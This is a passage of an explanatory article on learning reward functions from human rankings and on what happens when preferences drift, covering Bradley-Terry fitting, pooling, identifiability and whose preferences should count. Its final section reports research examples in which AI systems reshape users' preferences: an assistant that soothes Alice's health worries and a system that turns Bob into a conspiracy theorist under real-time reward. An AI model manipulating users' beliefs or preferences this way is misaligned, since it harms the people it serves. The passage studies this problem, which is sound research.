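# Changing human preferences and reward functions learned from rankings collected once

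## How a reward function is learned from rankings, and what it means for preferences to change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives better behaviour a higher number, and the system learns by trial and error to score well on it. For many tasks, nobody can write such a rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it is not clear how to calculate a score from the robot's sensor readings. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Developers who use RLHF collect many such judgments, infer a reward function that would explain them, and train the system on it.

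*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from rankings to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a system's goal from comparisons instead of numerical scores. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks before the name RLHF came into use, about ten years after the first proposals. In 2022, OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, an early language model for following written instructions.

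Developers usually collect the judgments over weeks or months and then treat them as lasting. Meanwhile, the people who gave them may learn more, change their minds or find themselves in different circumstances. Whether the reward function still reflects their preferences depends partly on how developers build it and partly on the kind of change.

### From rankings to a policy

The procedure starts with trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions that a person can judge, such as a robot's run or a whole conversation. People rank trajectories by ordering them from best to worst, and a ranking of two is called a comparison. Christiano and colleagues cut clips of one to two seconds from the runs of simulated robots and Atari players and showed them to contractors in pairs. The contractors marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, taking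 three to five seconds per pair on average. For InstructGPT, the trajectories were answers to a prompt. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

Next the developer records the order and fits a reward model, usually a neural network that takes in a trajectory and outputs one number. Fitting adjusts the network until trajectories that people ranked higher tend to get higher numbers. In the usual language-model pipeline, the developer then freezes the reward model. The last step is to train the policy, the rule the system uses to choose what to do. In a language model, the policy is the model itself. The policy produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores.

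Developers hold this last step back with a penalty. They maximise the average of

$$ r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} $$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how dearly the policy pays for moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It is needed because most of what the policy produces at this stage has no human judgment attached. The InstructGPT team had rankings for 33,000 prompts, and in the final stage trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all.

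### The formula that turns orders into numbers

An order alone does not fix a set of numbers. The developer also needs an assumption about how people answer, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers A to B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$ P(A \succ B) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} $$

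Suppose A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that the person picks A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. For a trajectory with many steps, they add up the rewards and compare the sums.

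The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt does not change any predicted choice. We therefore cannot tell from the rankings whether the person thought both answers were excellent or both were dreadful, and the zero point of the reward scale is a convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

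Longer rankings call for the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all $K$ trajectories, then the best of those that remain, and so on down:

$$ P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) \;=\; \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}} $$

If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking the best one first is 67%, and the chance of then ranking the middle one above the worst is 73%. The chance of ranking all three in order of reward is therefore 49%. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

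Developers can also split a ranking into all the pairs it contains, six for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine, and fit those. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that this keeps the data but loses the joint structure of the ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, for a linear reward function, fitting pairs and fitting whole rankings both converge on the true reward function as data accumulate, and that fitting whole rankings makes better use of a given amount of data. The InstructGPT team split its rankings but kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training, because the reward model overfitted when the pairs were shuffled.

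Fitting then comes down to one quantity. For each comparison in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, and write $\sigma(z)$ for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The developer chooses the reward model that minimises

$$ \mathcal{L}(r) \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] $$

The loss on a comparison is 0.31 when the reward model scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, and 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 lower. Minimising the average loss pushes the model towards the rewards under which the recorded choices were most likely.

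### Where time drops out

These formulas don't include the date of a judgment. Rafailov and colleagues describe a "static dataset of comparisons" drawn from a single hidden reward function, in which each record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The records that Christiano and colleagues describe hold two clips and the choice between them. Neither format records who made the judgment or when. A data vendor may well log both, but outsiders can rarely check. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, reports that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

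Even if the dataset records when each comparison was made, the loss is an average over all the comparisons, so their order doesn't affect it. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 90 choose A, then a year later another 100 people compare the same answers and 30 choose A. Fitting each year separately gives A a reward 2.2 higher than B's in the first year and 0.8 lower in the second. Fitting both years together, with 120 of 200 votes for A, gives A a reward 0.4 higher, a mild preference that matches neither year. Chess federations avoid this problem by updating ratings as new games are played, since players get better and worse. Researchers have developed a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards vary with time, but the standard pipeline doesn't use it.

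Some developers collect rankings more than once. Kaufmann and colleagues describe RLHF as a method in which people refine the objective step by step instead of fixing it ahead of time, and their survey concentrates on work that gathers feedback interactively. The InstructGPT team notes that collection and training can be repeated indefinitely, though most of its comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a typical contract as weekly batches over about six weeks, and cites 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2. Developers run these extra rounds because the model has changed, not to track changes in people's preferences. A newer model writes different answers, and a reward model fitted to the old ones may misjudge them. In some experiments by Christiano and colleagues, training on early comparisons alone went badly for that reason. New rounds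 may also capture a change in people's preferences, but if the developer pools them with the old rounds, fitting one reward model to all the data blurs that change.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to make each winner more probable and each loser less probable, relative to the starting model. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward, so it also assumes that a single reward function, unchanging over time, underlies all the comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) finds the single-reward assumption in later variants as well.

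Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward, but human preferences "constantly drift". He adds that they may shift while a person works through a long series of examples, which the fitting procedure treats as independent. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he calls this a problem for collecting a label and then training on it repeatedly. He makes these points in principle and does not estimate how far or how fast preferences drift. A developer who retrains twice a year would have trouble with a preference that changes completely every month but not with one that moves a little in ten years, though both count as unstable.

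### Five ways to get a different ranking

*Preference drift* is a change over time in the reward function that best describes the judgments of a person or group, as distinct from noise in single answers. We can observe only changed answers, such as somebody ranking A above B last year and B above A when asked the same question today. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data and describes it as "Labels change over time", which fits at least five different events.

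Suppose Ana rates a cooking assistant's answers to a question about how to roast a chicken. Answer A is two pages long and covers brining, resting times and the reasons for each. Answer B is six lines long. Ana ranked A first last October, but she ranks B first this October.

Ana may now want something different. She has had a baby and gets to the kitchen at seven, so two pages are no use to her. Her old ranking was right when she gave it but is now out of date. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants whose users' preferences evolve, cites psychological research in which preferences shift with experience, social roles and life events.

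Her ranking may also change because she has learned something, even if her life is the same. She followed answer A's brining time, and the chicken was too salty to eat. She wanted a good dinner last year and wants one now, so the old ranking was a mistake by her own standards even when she gave it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to capture this kind of change with a browser extension that asks for a rating just after a conversation with a language model and again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a talk about travel. Over two weeks, the study captured 182 conversations and got second reflections on 71. Ratings of trust changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants attributed this to having checked the results, not to the passing of time. The evidence is thin because there were only eight participants,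 and the trust result was just under the usual significance threshold in a study that measured six qualities. Participants also rated conversations one by one, so the study cannot show whether any rankings would have reversed. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for RLHF because people who compare answers for a living seldom try them out.

A third possibility is that Ana applies a different standard. Last year she took "more helpful" on the form to mean complete, and this year she takes it to mean easy to follow with greasy hands, though what she would want in her own kitchen has not changed. Researchers who study questionnaires call this response shift. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, the term goes back to 1979, when Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves *more* dogmatic afterwards,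 yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard and colleagues proposed that the participants' internal standard for dogmatism had changed. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three types of response shift, in which people recalibrate their scale, give the components of a quality new weights, or redefine the quality.

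This affects rankings only in some cases. If Ana has become harder to please and would now mark both answers down by the same amount, her ratings fall but her ranking stays the same, because the difference between the two rewards hasn't changed. New weights or a new definition can reverse the ranking. With new weights, the distinction between a changed standard and a changed want is unclear, and the ranking alone can't settle it. In paid labelling, instructions can also change the standard. The InstructGPT team told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could rank the same two answers in opposite orders under those rules without changing her mind.

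Perhaps nobody asked Ana this October because she had left the job. Her replacement, Ben, has always liked short recipes. Neither of them has changed, but in a dataset without names, replacing Ana with Ben looks the same as Ana changing her mind. The group's preferences have drifted in the sense of the definition, even though no individual's have. The remedy therefore depends on who is asked and how much each person's answers count, and asking Ana again would not help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes the usual practice as using one reward model for everyone's pooled answers.

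The remaining explanation is noise. Ana's reward gap might still be 1 in favour of the long answer, and she might have picked the short one this time because she was tired or the two were close. Under Bradley-Terry, she picks the short one 27% of the time, so if she compares the pair twice, the chance that her choices differ is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%. In a large set of such pairs, nearly four in ten choices would therefore change between two rounds, whether an hour or a year apart, without any drift in preferences. The share falls to 21% at a gap of 2 and 9% at a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues kept it above zero even for wide gaps by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice.

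It is hard to tell from agreement rates alone whether labellers disagree because of noise or because their preferences differ. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Different tastes could explain that rate, but so could noisy choices by people with the same taste, if the rewards of the two responses in every pair differed by about 1.6. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports substantial disagreement even among labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

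The cause of a change also determines how widely it applies. A reward model is meant to score trajectories nobody ranked, and scoring ones unlike those in the data is extrapolation. From Ana's old ranking and others like it, a reward model may have learned that long answers are good, and it will apply that to questions about tax forms and sore knees. If she now prefers short answers because she is short of time, that preference probably holds for much of what she asks. If she has found out that one brining time was wrong, the change applies to hardly anything beyond that recipe. If she was tired, it should not be applied to other questions at all. Even a real change of preference may do no damage if it concerns answers the policy would never give, or if the policy's best answer is still the best.

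Two separate questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether people's rankings change, after accounting for noise and for changes in who is asked. The second is whether that change matters for trajectories that nobody ranked.

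## Statistical theory: what old rankings can and cannot reveal about present preferences

We can narrow both questions mathematically before anyone runs a survey. If we assume that preferences have changed by a certain amount, we can calculate what reward function a Bradley-Terry model will learn from the old rankings and how large its errors will be on trajectories outside them. We still need evidence to know how much preferences have actually changed.

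### Pooling rankings from two periods

For example, people might once have preferred answer A to answer B 80% of the time but now prefer it 30% of the time. A developer has 10,000 comparisons of the two, 7,000 from before the change and 3,000 from after it. Answer A won 5,600 of the old comparisons and 900 of the new ones, so its win rate across all the comparisons is 65%.

Write $d$ for A's reward minus B's. The average loss over the pooled data is

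$$ L(d) \;=\; -\,0.65\,\log\sigma(d)\;-\;0.35\,\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big) $$

and its slope is $\sigma(d)-0.65$. The loss is therefore lowest where the predicted rate equals the pooled rate, at $d=\log(0.65/0.35)=+0.62$. The true gap today is $\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$. The fit has the wrong sign, and a policy trained on it will favour an answer that people now turn down 70% of the time. The developer would get no warning from the loss, because the fit reproduces the pooled rate exactly. More data in the same proportions would only make the 0.62 more precise.

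If a share $s$ of the comparisons is new, the pooled rate is $0.8(1-s)+0.3s$, or $0.8-0.5s$, which falls to one half at $s=0.6$. More than 60% of the data must therefore be new before the fit gets the order right. With 7,000 old comparisons, the developer needs more than 10,500 new ones. If comparisons arrive at a steady rate and the change came after two years of collecting, the fit will have the order wrong for another three years. Even once the order is right, the fit will understate the gap. With 80% new data, the fitted gap is −0.41, about half the true value.

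For any pair whose order has reversed, the share of new data must exceed

$$ \frac{p_{\text{old}}-0.5}{p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{new}}} $$

where the two $p$'s are the old and new rates of choosing A. A fall from 95% to 45% needs 90% new data, while a fall from 55% to 5% needs only 10%, though both are falls of 50 points. Strong old preferences take longest to wash out. The error is at least cheap in the 45% case, since people there hardly mind which answer they get. A developer can also shrink the old share by discounting old data, at the price of having to choose a rate.

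With more than two answers, the share depends on which other answers were compared. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. One of their examples is a date that the developer ignores. They prove that if data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others.

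Adding a third answer, C, to the example can change the share of new data needed to correct the order. In the old period, C ranked between the other two, losing to A 67% of the time and beating B 67% of the time. Now almost everybody finds it useless, and it loses to A 97% of the time and to B 99% of the time. If 65% of the data are new, B wins 52.5% of its pooled comparisons with A, but the fit still puts A first because A has the higher average win rate, 67% against 64%. The share of new data needed has risen from 60% to 69%, purely because of how A and B did against C. If C had been useless before and middling now, the share could have fallen to about 52%.

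Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee, from comparisons alone, that the pooled reward is a fair average of the two periods. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this, because each one records which answer won but not how much the choice mattered.

Their experiment used a dataset in which people had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. The halves differ in their instructions rather than their dates, but a developer who changed the instructions midway and pooled all the data would get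 the same mixture. Discarding the helpfulness half would not have solved the problem, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response.

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* that simply mixing datasets weights each by its share of the total, so the reward model tends towards the preferences in the largest one. They mixed data from different sources, but the same arithmetic applies when a large archive of old rankings is mixed with a small batch of new ones, so the model tends towards the old preferences.

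An unrecorded variable does have a measurable effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, and calculated how much of the variation in scores was explained by the answers. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. A low share is a reason to look for a variable missing from the records. That variable could be the date, but differences between labellers or instructions would also lower the share.

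### Why one date is not enough

A developer who collected rankings only once cannot tell from them whether preferences have since changed. The 7,000 old comparisons give an estimated gap of +1.39, but the recorded choices were equally probable whether the preference then held steady or reversed the next morning. A million more comparisons from the same week would make the estimate more precise but still would not show whether the preference later changed.

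Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, since no amount of that data can tell them apart. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same result in use, such as the same best policy. They analyse a fixed reward, but the same reasoning applies to one that changes. All possible histories of a changing reward that agree on the day of collection belong in one group, and the ambiguity matters if the best policy today differs between them.

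A difference between older and younger labellers in one dataset does not establish that people's preferences change as they age, since it could also come from having grown up in different decades. Dated rankings collected over a six-week contract can show change within those weeks, but they are weak evidence about the next two years.

A second round of rankings shows how far preferences moved between the two dates, but a forecast still needs an assumption about how they move. Suppose the gap was +1.39 in January, when people chose A 80% of the time, and −0.85 the following January, when they chose it 30% of the time. At least three assumptions fit both rounds perfectly but give different forecasts for the next January. If the gap is falling in a straight line, it will reach −3.08, and people will choose A 4% of the time. If a one-time event caused the change, such as the arrival of a better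 alternative, the rate will stay at 30%. If the preference follows a two-year cycle, the rate will return to 80%.

Statisticians who rank sports teams have worked on this for decades. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, list several of the assumptions in use. Some models treat each team's strength as a random process, some build each period's strength from the one before, and some let the weight of old games decay exponentially. Their own method assumes only that strengths change smoothly. It estimates strength at a given moment from games in a window around it, counting nearer games more, and as data accumulate its relative error stays, with high probability, below

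$$ C_1\sqrt{\frac{1}{nMh}}\;+\;C_2\,h^2 $$

Here $n$ is the number of teams, $M$ is the smallest number of games between any two of them, $h$ is the width of the window, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the window includes more games. The second term is bias from drift, which grows as the window includes older games. Halving the window cuts the bias to a quarter and raises the noise by 41%. With 32 times as much data, the best window is half as wide and the error falls to a quarter.

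Dated rankings can therefore track drift, but under conditions that preference data often fail to meet. The smoothness assumption rules out sudden changes, such as the arrival of Ana's baby. The bound also covers only times within the collection period. The present is at the edge of that period, with data only from before it, and the future is outside it. Unlike basketball teams, which play each other repeatedly, the same two answers may never be shown to a labeller twice.

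Reward models avoid the last difficulty by sharing information between responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing a separate score for each item with one shared function. Because of this sharing, an outdated preference can also affect the scores of responses that nobody has compared.

### An error that the old trajectories cannot show

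In this example, each answer from a cooking assistant has two features, the number of useful steps and the number of paragraphs of background. The reward is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A year ago Ana liked both features, and her weights were (1, 1). Now she is short of time and her weights are (1, −0.5), so each paragraph of background lowers the reward by half of what a useful step adds. Last year she ranked the first three answers below, but nobody has ranked the fourth.

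| Answer (steps, background) | Ranked? | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | Yes | 4 | 2.5 |
| (5, 2) | Yes | 7 | 4 |
| (6, 8) | No | 14 | 2 |

The three ranked answers keep their order. If the developer asked Ana to rank them again, her ranking would most likely match last year's, and the developer might conclude that her preferences were stable. But a policy trained on the old reward will choose (6, 8) over (5, 2), because (6, 8) scores 14 and (5, 2) scores 7 under the old weights. Under her current weights, they score 2 and 4.

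The change does not show up in the old set because its answers differ in only one direction. Each answer has two more useful steps and one more paragraph than the answer ranked below it, so the comparisons depend only on twice the weight on useful steps plus the weight on paragraphs. That sum was 3 and is now 1.5. Any weights that keep it above zero give the same order, whatever score they give an answer with eight paragraphs of background.

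Choice frequencies would give a partial warning. Under Bradley-Terry, Ana's probability of picking the better of two neighbouring answers has fallen from 95% to 82%. With 20 choices at each date, that drop could easily be chance. With 100 it would be about three standard errors, which is reasonably convincing, but few datasets repeat a comparison 100 times. The cause would also be unclear, because halving the old weights to (0.5, 0.5) would also predict 82%. Those weights describe someone with the same tastes who answers less consistently, and under them (6, 8) is still the best answer, by 7 to 3.5.

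Retraining on fresh rankings of the same three answers would not fix the policy. Many pairs of weights put neighbouring answers 1.5 apart, and a common penalty breaks the tie by favouring the smallest. Here these are (0.6, 0.3), which give (6, 8) a score of 6 and (5, 2) a score of 3.6. Asking Ana to compare (5, 2) with (5, 3) works much better. Only the background differs between them, and her rate of choosing the longer answer falls from 73% to 38%. Together with the 82%, the new rate determines both weights.

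Zhu and colleagues prove the general version for a linear reward that does not change. More data shrink the error in the weights only along directions in which the ranked trajectories differ. In Ana's case, the data provide no information about the direction (1, −2), which is at right angles to (2, 1). They also construct a problem with four actions in which picking the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset. A pessimistic method, which marks down actions that the data cover poorly, avoids this failure. It could also keep a policy from choosing (6, 8), but only because nobody had ranked anything like it. The markdown depends on the amount of data, not their age. If last year's rankings had included plenty of long answers, the pessimistic method would have marked (6, 8) down only slightly and still recommended it.

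When the features stay fixed and only the weights move, we can bound the damage. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of trajectory $x$ and $\Delta w$ for the change in weights. The reward gap between $x$ and $y$ then changes by $\Delta w\cdot(\phi(x)-\phi(y))$, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

$$ \big|\Delta w\cdot(\phi(x)-\phi(y))\big| \;\le\; \lVert \Delta w\rVert \;\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert $$

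The error can be as large as the change in weights times the distance between the trajectories' features. Ana's weights moved by 1.5, and (6, 8) is 6.1 away from (5, 2), so the reward gap could have changed by as much as 9.1. It changed by 9, from +7 to −2. Neighbouring answers in the old set are only 2.2 apart, and their gap changed by 1.5. The same drift can therefore cause a larger error the further a policy moves from what people ranked, which is another reason for the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model.

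The product also limits how much reward a policy can lose. Let $\hat{x}$ be the best trajectory under the old reward and $x^*$ the best under the new one. Since $\hat{x}$ scored at least as well as $x^*$ under the old weights, it now falls short of $x^*$ by at most $\lVert\Delta w\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x^*)-\phi(\hat{x})\rVert$. For Ana the limit is 9.1 and the actual loss is 2. Many changes cause no loss. If the weight on background had fallen from 1 to 0, (6, 8) would still have been her best answer, by 6 to 5. It stops being the best only when the weight drops below −1/6.

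The bound is at best a rough guide for a neural reward model, because Zhu and colleagues treat the features as known and fixed. They note that in InstructGPT, training could change the features too. And if people come to care about something that no feature measures, no new set of weights will describe what they want.

### Constant tastes in changing circumstances

We have assumed so far that Ana's weights changed. Stigler and Becker (1977) argued instead, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They thought that when behaviour changes, we should look for a change in prices, incomes, skills or knowledge before concluding that people want something new.

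Their model separates what people buy from what they want. A household combines the goods it buys with its own time, skill and knowledge to produce the things it values, called commodities. Preferences over commodities stay constant, while the cost of producing them changes. Somebody who listens to a lot of good music becomes better at appreciating it. The same enjoyment then takes less listening time to produce, so the person consumes more of it, even though they don't value it more than before. With heroin, past use reduces the euphoria that a given dose produces, and a user whose demand for euphoria responds little to its cost will take more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it.

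Stigler and Becker treat habit as a way to avoid the effort of gathering information and deciding afresh, which explains why people stick with an old choice through a temporary change. In their account, advertising changes what consumers believe a product will do for them, whether or not that belief is correct. They explain fashion as a constant desire for social distinction, with changes only in which clothes confer it.

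For reward learning, this amounts to one fixed reward over a richer description of the situation. Let $s$ be 0 when Ana has time and 1 when she does not. With $\phi_1$ for useful steps and $\phi_2$ for background, both sets of weights come from a single formula:

$$ r(\phi,s)\;=\;\phi_1+\phi_2-1.5\,s\,\phi_2 $$

Ana's preferences have drifted only if we describe the answers without describing her evening. The formula solves the pooling problem because last October's rankings no longer contradict this October's. If the same kind of change lay behind A and B, recording it would let the developer recover the +1.39 and the −0.85 separately from the mixed data. The developer can keep the old rankings, which still apply to people with time to spare and to Ana when she has time again. The formula can also give a forecast if somebody can forecast $s$. If $s$ stands for a habit or belief that the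 assistant helps to form, somebody still has to decide which period's preferences should count.

This requires much more data. The developer must record the situation with every comparison. Recording whether the person is in a hurry is easy, but recording Ana's discovery at her own table that the brining time was wrong is harder. The situation must also vary. If everybody had time to spare during collection, the developer could not estimate the −1.5 from any number of rankings. Fang and colleagues review Bradley-Terry models that include descriptions of the situation, and note that the theory is largely unfinished for models that account for who is judging.

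If people's tastes hardly differ, as Stigler and Becker claim, a developer can learn on a single day what Ana will want when she is busy by asking people who are busy already. That assumption may well fail, since busy people could differ from Ana in other ways that affect their rankings. It is safer to follow the same people while their circumstances change, preferably at random. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a discussion paper that borrows the title of Stigler and Becker's essay, took this approach, using a randomised programme that changed participants' opportunities. It examined whether their attitudes to risk, their competitiveness and their confidence changed as a result. People differed considerably from one another at a single point in time, which casts doubt on using other people's rankings to predict Ana's.

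Critics can object that the theory cannot be disproved, because whenever somebody reverses a ranking, a defender can point to some unrecorded knowledge or skill. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They also make a similar objection to explanations based on changing tastes, arguing that these offer "endless degrees of freedom" and can explain anything, whereas prices and incomes follow known laws. The objection applies equally to a reward function that a developer refits every month without investigating why it changed and to a fixed reward function with a long list of situations that nobody measured.

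A developer could test whether a particular reward model can treat tastes as constant. The developer would fit the reward to one year's rankings, with the situations recorded, and then freeze it. The next year, the developer would update only the situations and use the frozen reward to predict the new rankings, including some of trajectories unlike the old ones. If it predicts about as well as a reward refitted to the new year's data, constant tastes are a good enough description for that use. If it does much worse, either tastes have changed or the records omit something that matters, and the developer needs new rankings in both cases.

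## Normative theory: whose preferences count when a person changes

Suppose a developer collects new rankings and correctly learns both of Ana's reward functions, last year's and this year's. The two still score the long recipe differently, and more rankings won't settle which one the assistant should follow. This year's seems the obvious choice, since she is the one who has to cook tonight. The choice is much less obvious if she might come to regret the change, or if the assistant helped cause it.

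Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it does something Alice asked for. In a second version, developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turned out to satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she made the first request.

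### A decision problem in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for what happens next and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

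- $\mathcal{S}$, the situations that the outside world can be in.
- $\Theta$, the cognitive states that the person can be in.
- $\mathcal{A}$, the actions that the AI system can take.
- $\mathcal{T}$, a rule that gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action.
- $R_\theta$, a reward function for each cognitive state $\theta$.

Because $\mathcal{T}$ covers cognitive states as well as situations, the system's actions can change what the person wants. A cognitive state includes anything in the person that affects how they evaluate the system's behaviour, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. The definition is this broad because reward learning can't reliably separate beliefs and moods from preferences. For instance, a developer who learns from clicks will infer that people like clickbait. Under this definition, Ana's discovery about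 the brining time changed her reward function, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that a new belief should count as a new preference.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps at which the person is in some other cognitive state. Somebody can therefore have a view today on how the system should treat them if they changed. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best under every reward function that the person could come to have. Over $H$ steps, this means

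$$ \bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;=\;\varnothing $$

Changed preferences don't always make a problem ambiguous, since the same policy can be best before and after the change.

To say that a system influenced somebody, we also need to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare every policy with one that does nothing. A policy influences the person if their reward functions are likely to change differently than they would under the do-nothing policy, even if the difference is a side effect. In practice, it can be hard to define doing nothing. For social media feeds, researchers have used a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all as the baseline.

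### Scoring each moment by the preferences of that moment

The main example concerns Bob. At each step, a system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or does nothing, in which case he stays or goes back to being his ordinary self. His rewards are:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
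| Ordinary | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer. Bob the believer wants the system always to show it, even if he loses interest. No policy is best for both of them, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

A developer might try scoring each step by the reward function Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Bob starts as his ordinary self. Doing nothing earns 10 per step. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, but it makes Bob a believer, and each one after that earns 100. Over $H$ steps, the totals are

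$$ \text{do nothing: } 10H \qquad\qquad \text{always influence: } -100+100(H-1)=100H-200 $$

Over one step, doing nothing scores 10 and influencing Bob scores −100. Over two steps the scores are 20 and 0, over three steps 30 and 100, and over ten steps 100 and 800. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist straight away, though he starts out strongly against it.

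Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic problems with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average reward per step can be higher after the change than the best average available without it, every optimal policy will cause the change once the horizon is long enough. They see real-time reward as the closest match to recommender systems that use reinforcement learning, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

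Even if the numbers are right, they show that Bob is better off as a believer only if 100 points for the believer are worth the same as 100 points for ordinary Bob, and if how well a life goes is the sum of its moments. Another example from the same paper casts further doubt on the first assumption. In one cognitive state, doing nothing is worth 5 and influence is worth 0. In the other, doing nothing is worth 25 and influence 20. In both states, the person prefers by 5 points that the system do nothing. Real-time reward still favours influence, because everything scores 20 points higher in the second state. Over ten steps, the policy that maximises real-time reward earns 185, while doing nothing earns 50.

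Rankings don't fix the zero point of the reward scale learned from them, so a developer who asked for rankings in each state would find the 5-point gap both times and learn nothing about the extra 20 points. Whether the system should change the person would then depend on where the developer happened to set zero for each state.

### Scoring everything by the preferences on record

A developer who collects rankings once and freezes the reward model avoids comparing different versions of Bob. On one reading, this is what Carroll and colleagues call the initial-reward objective:

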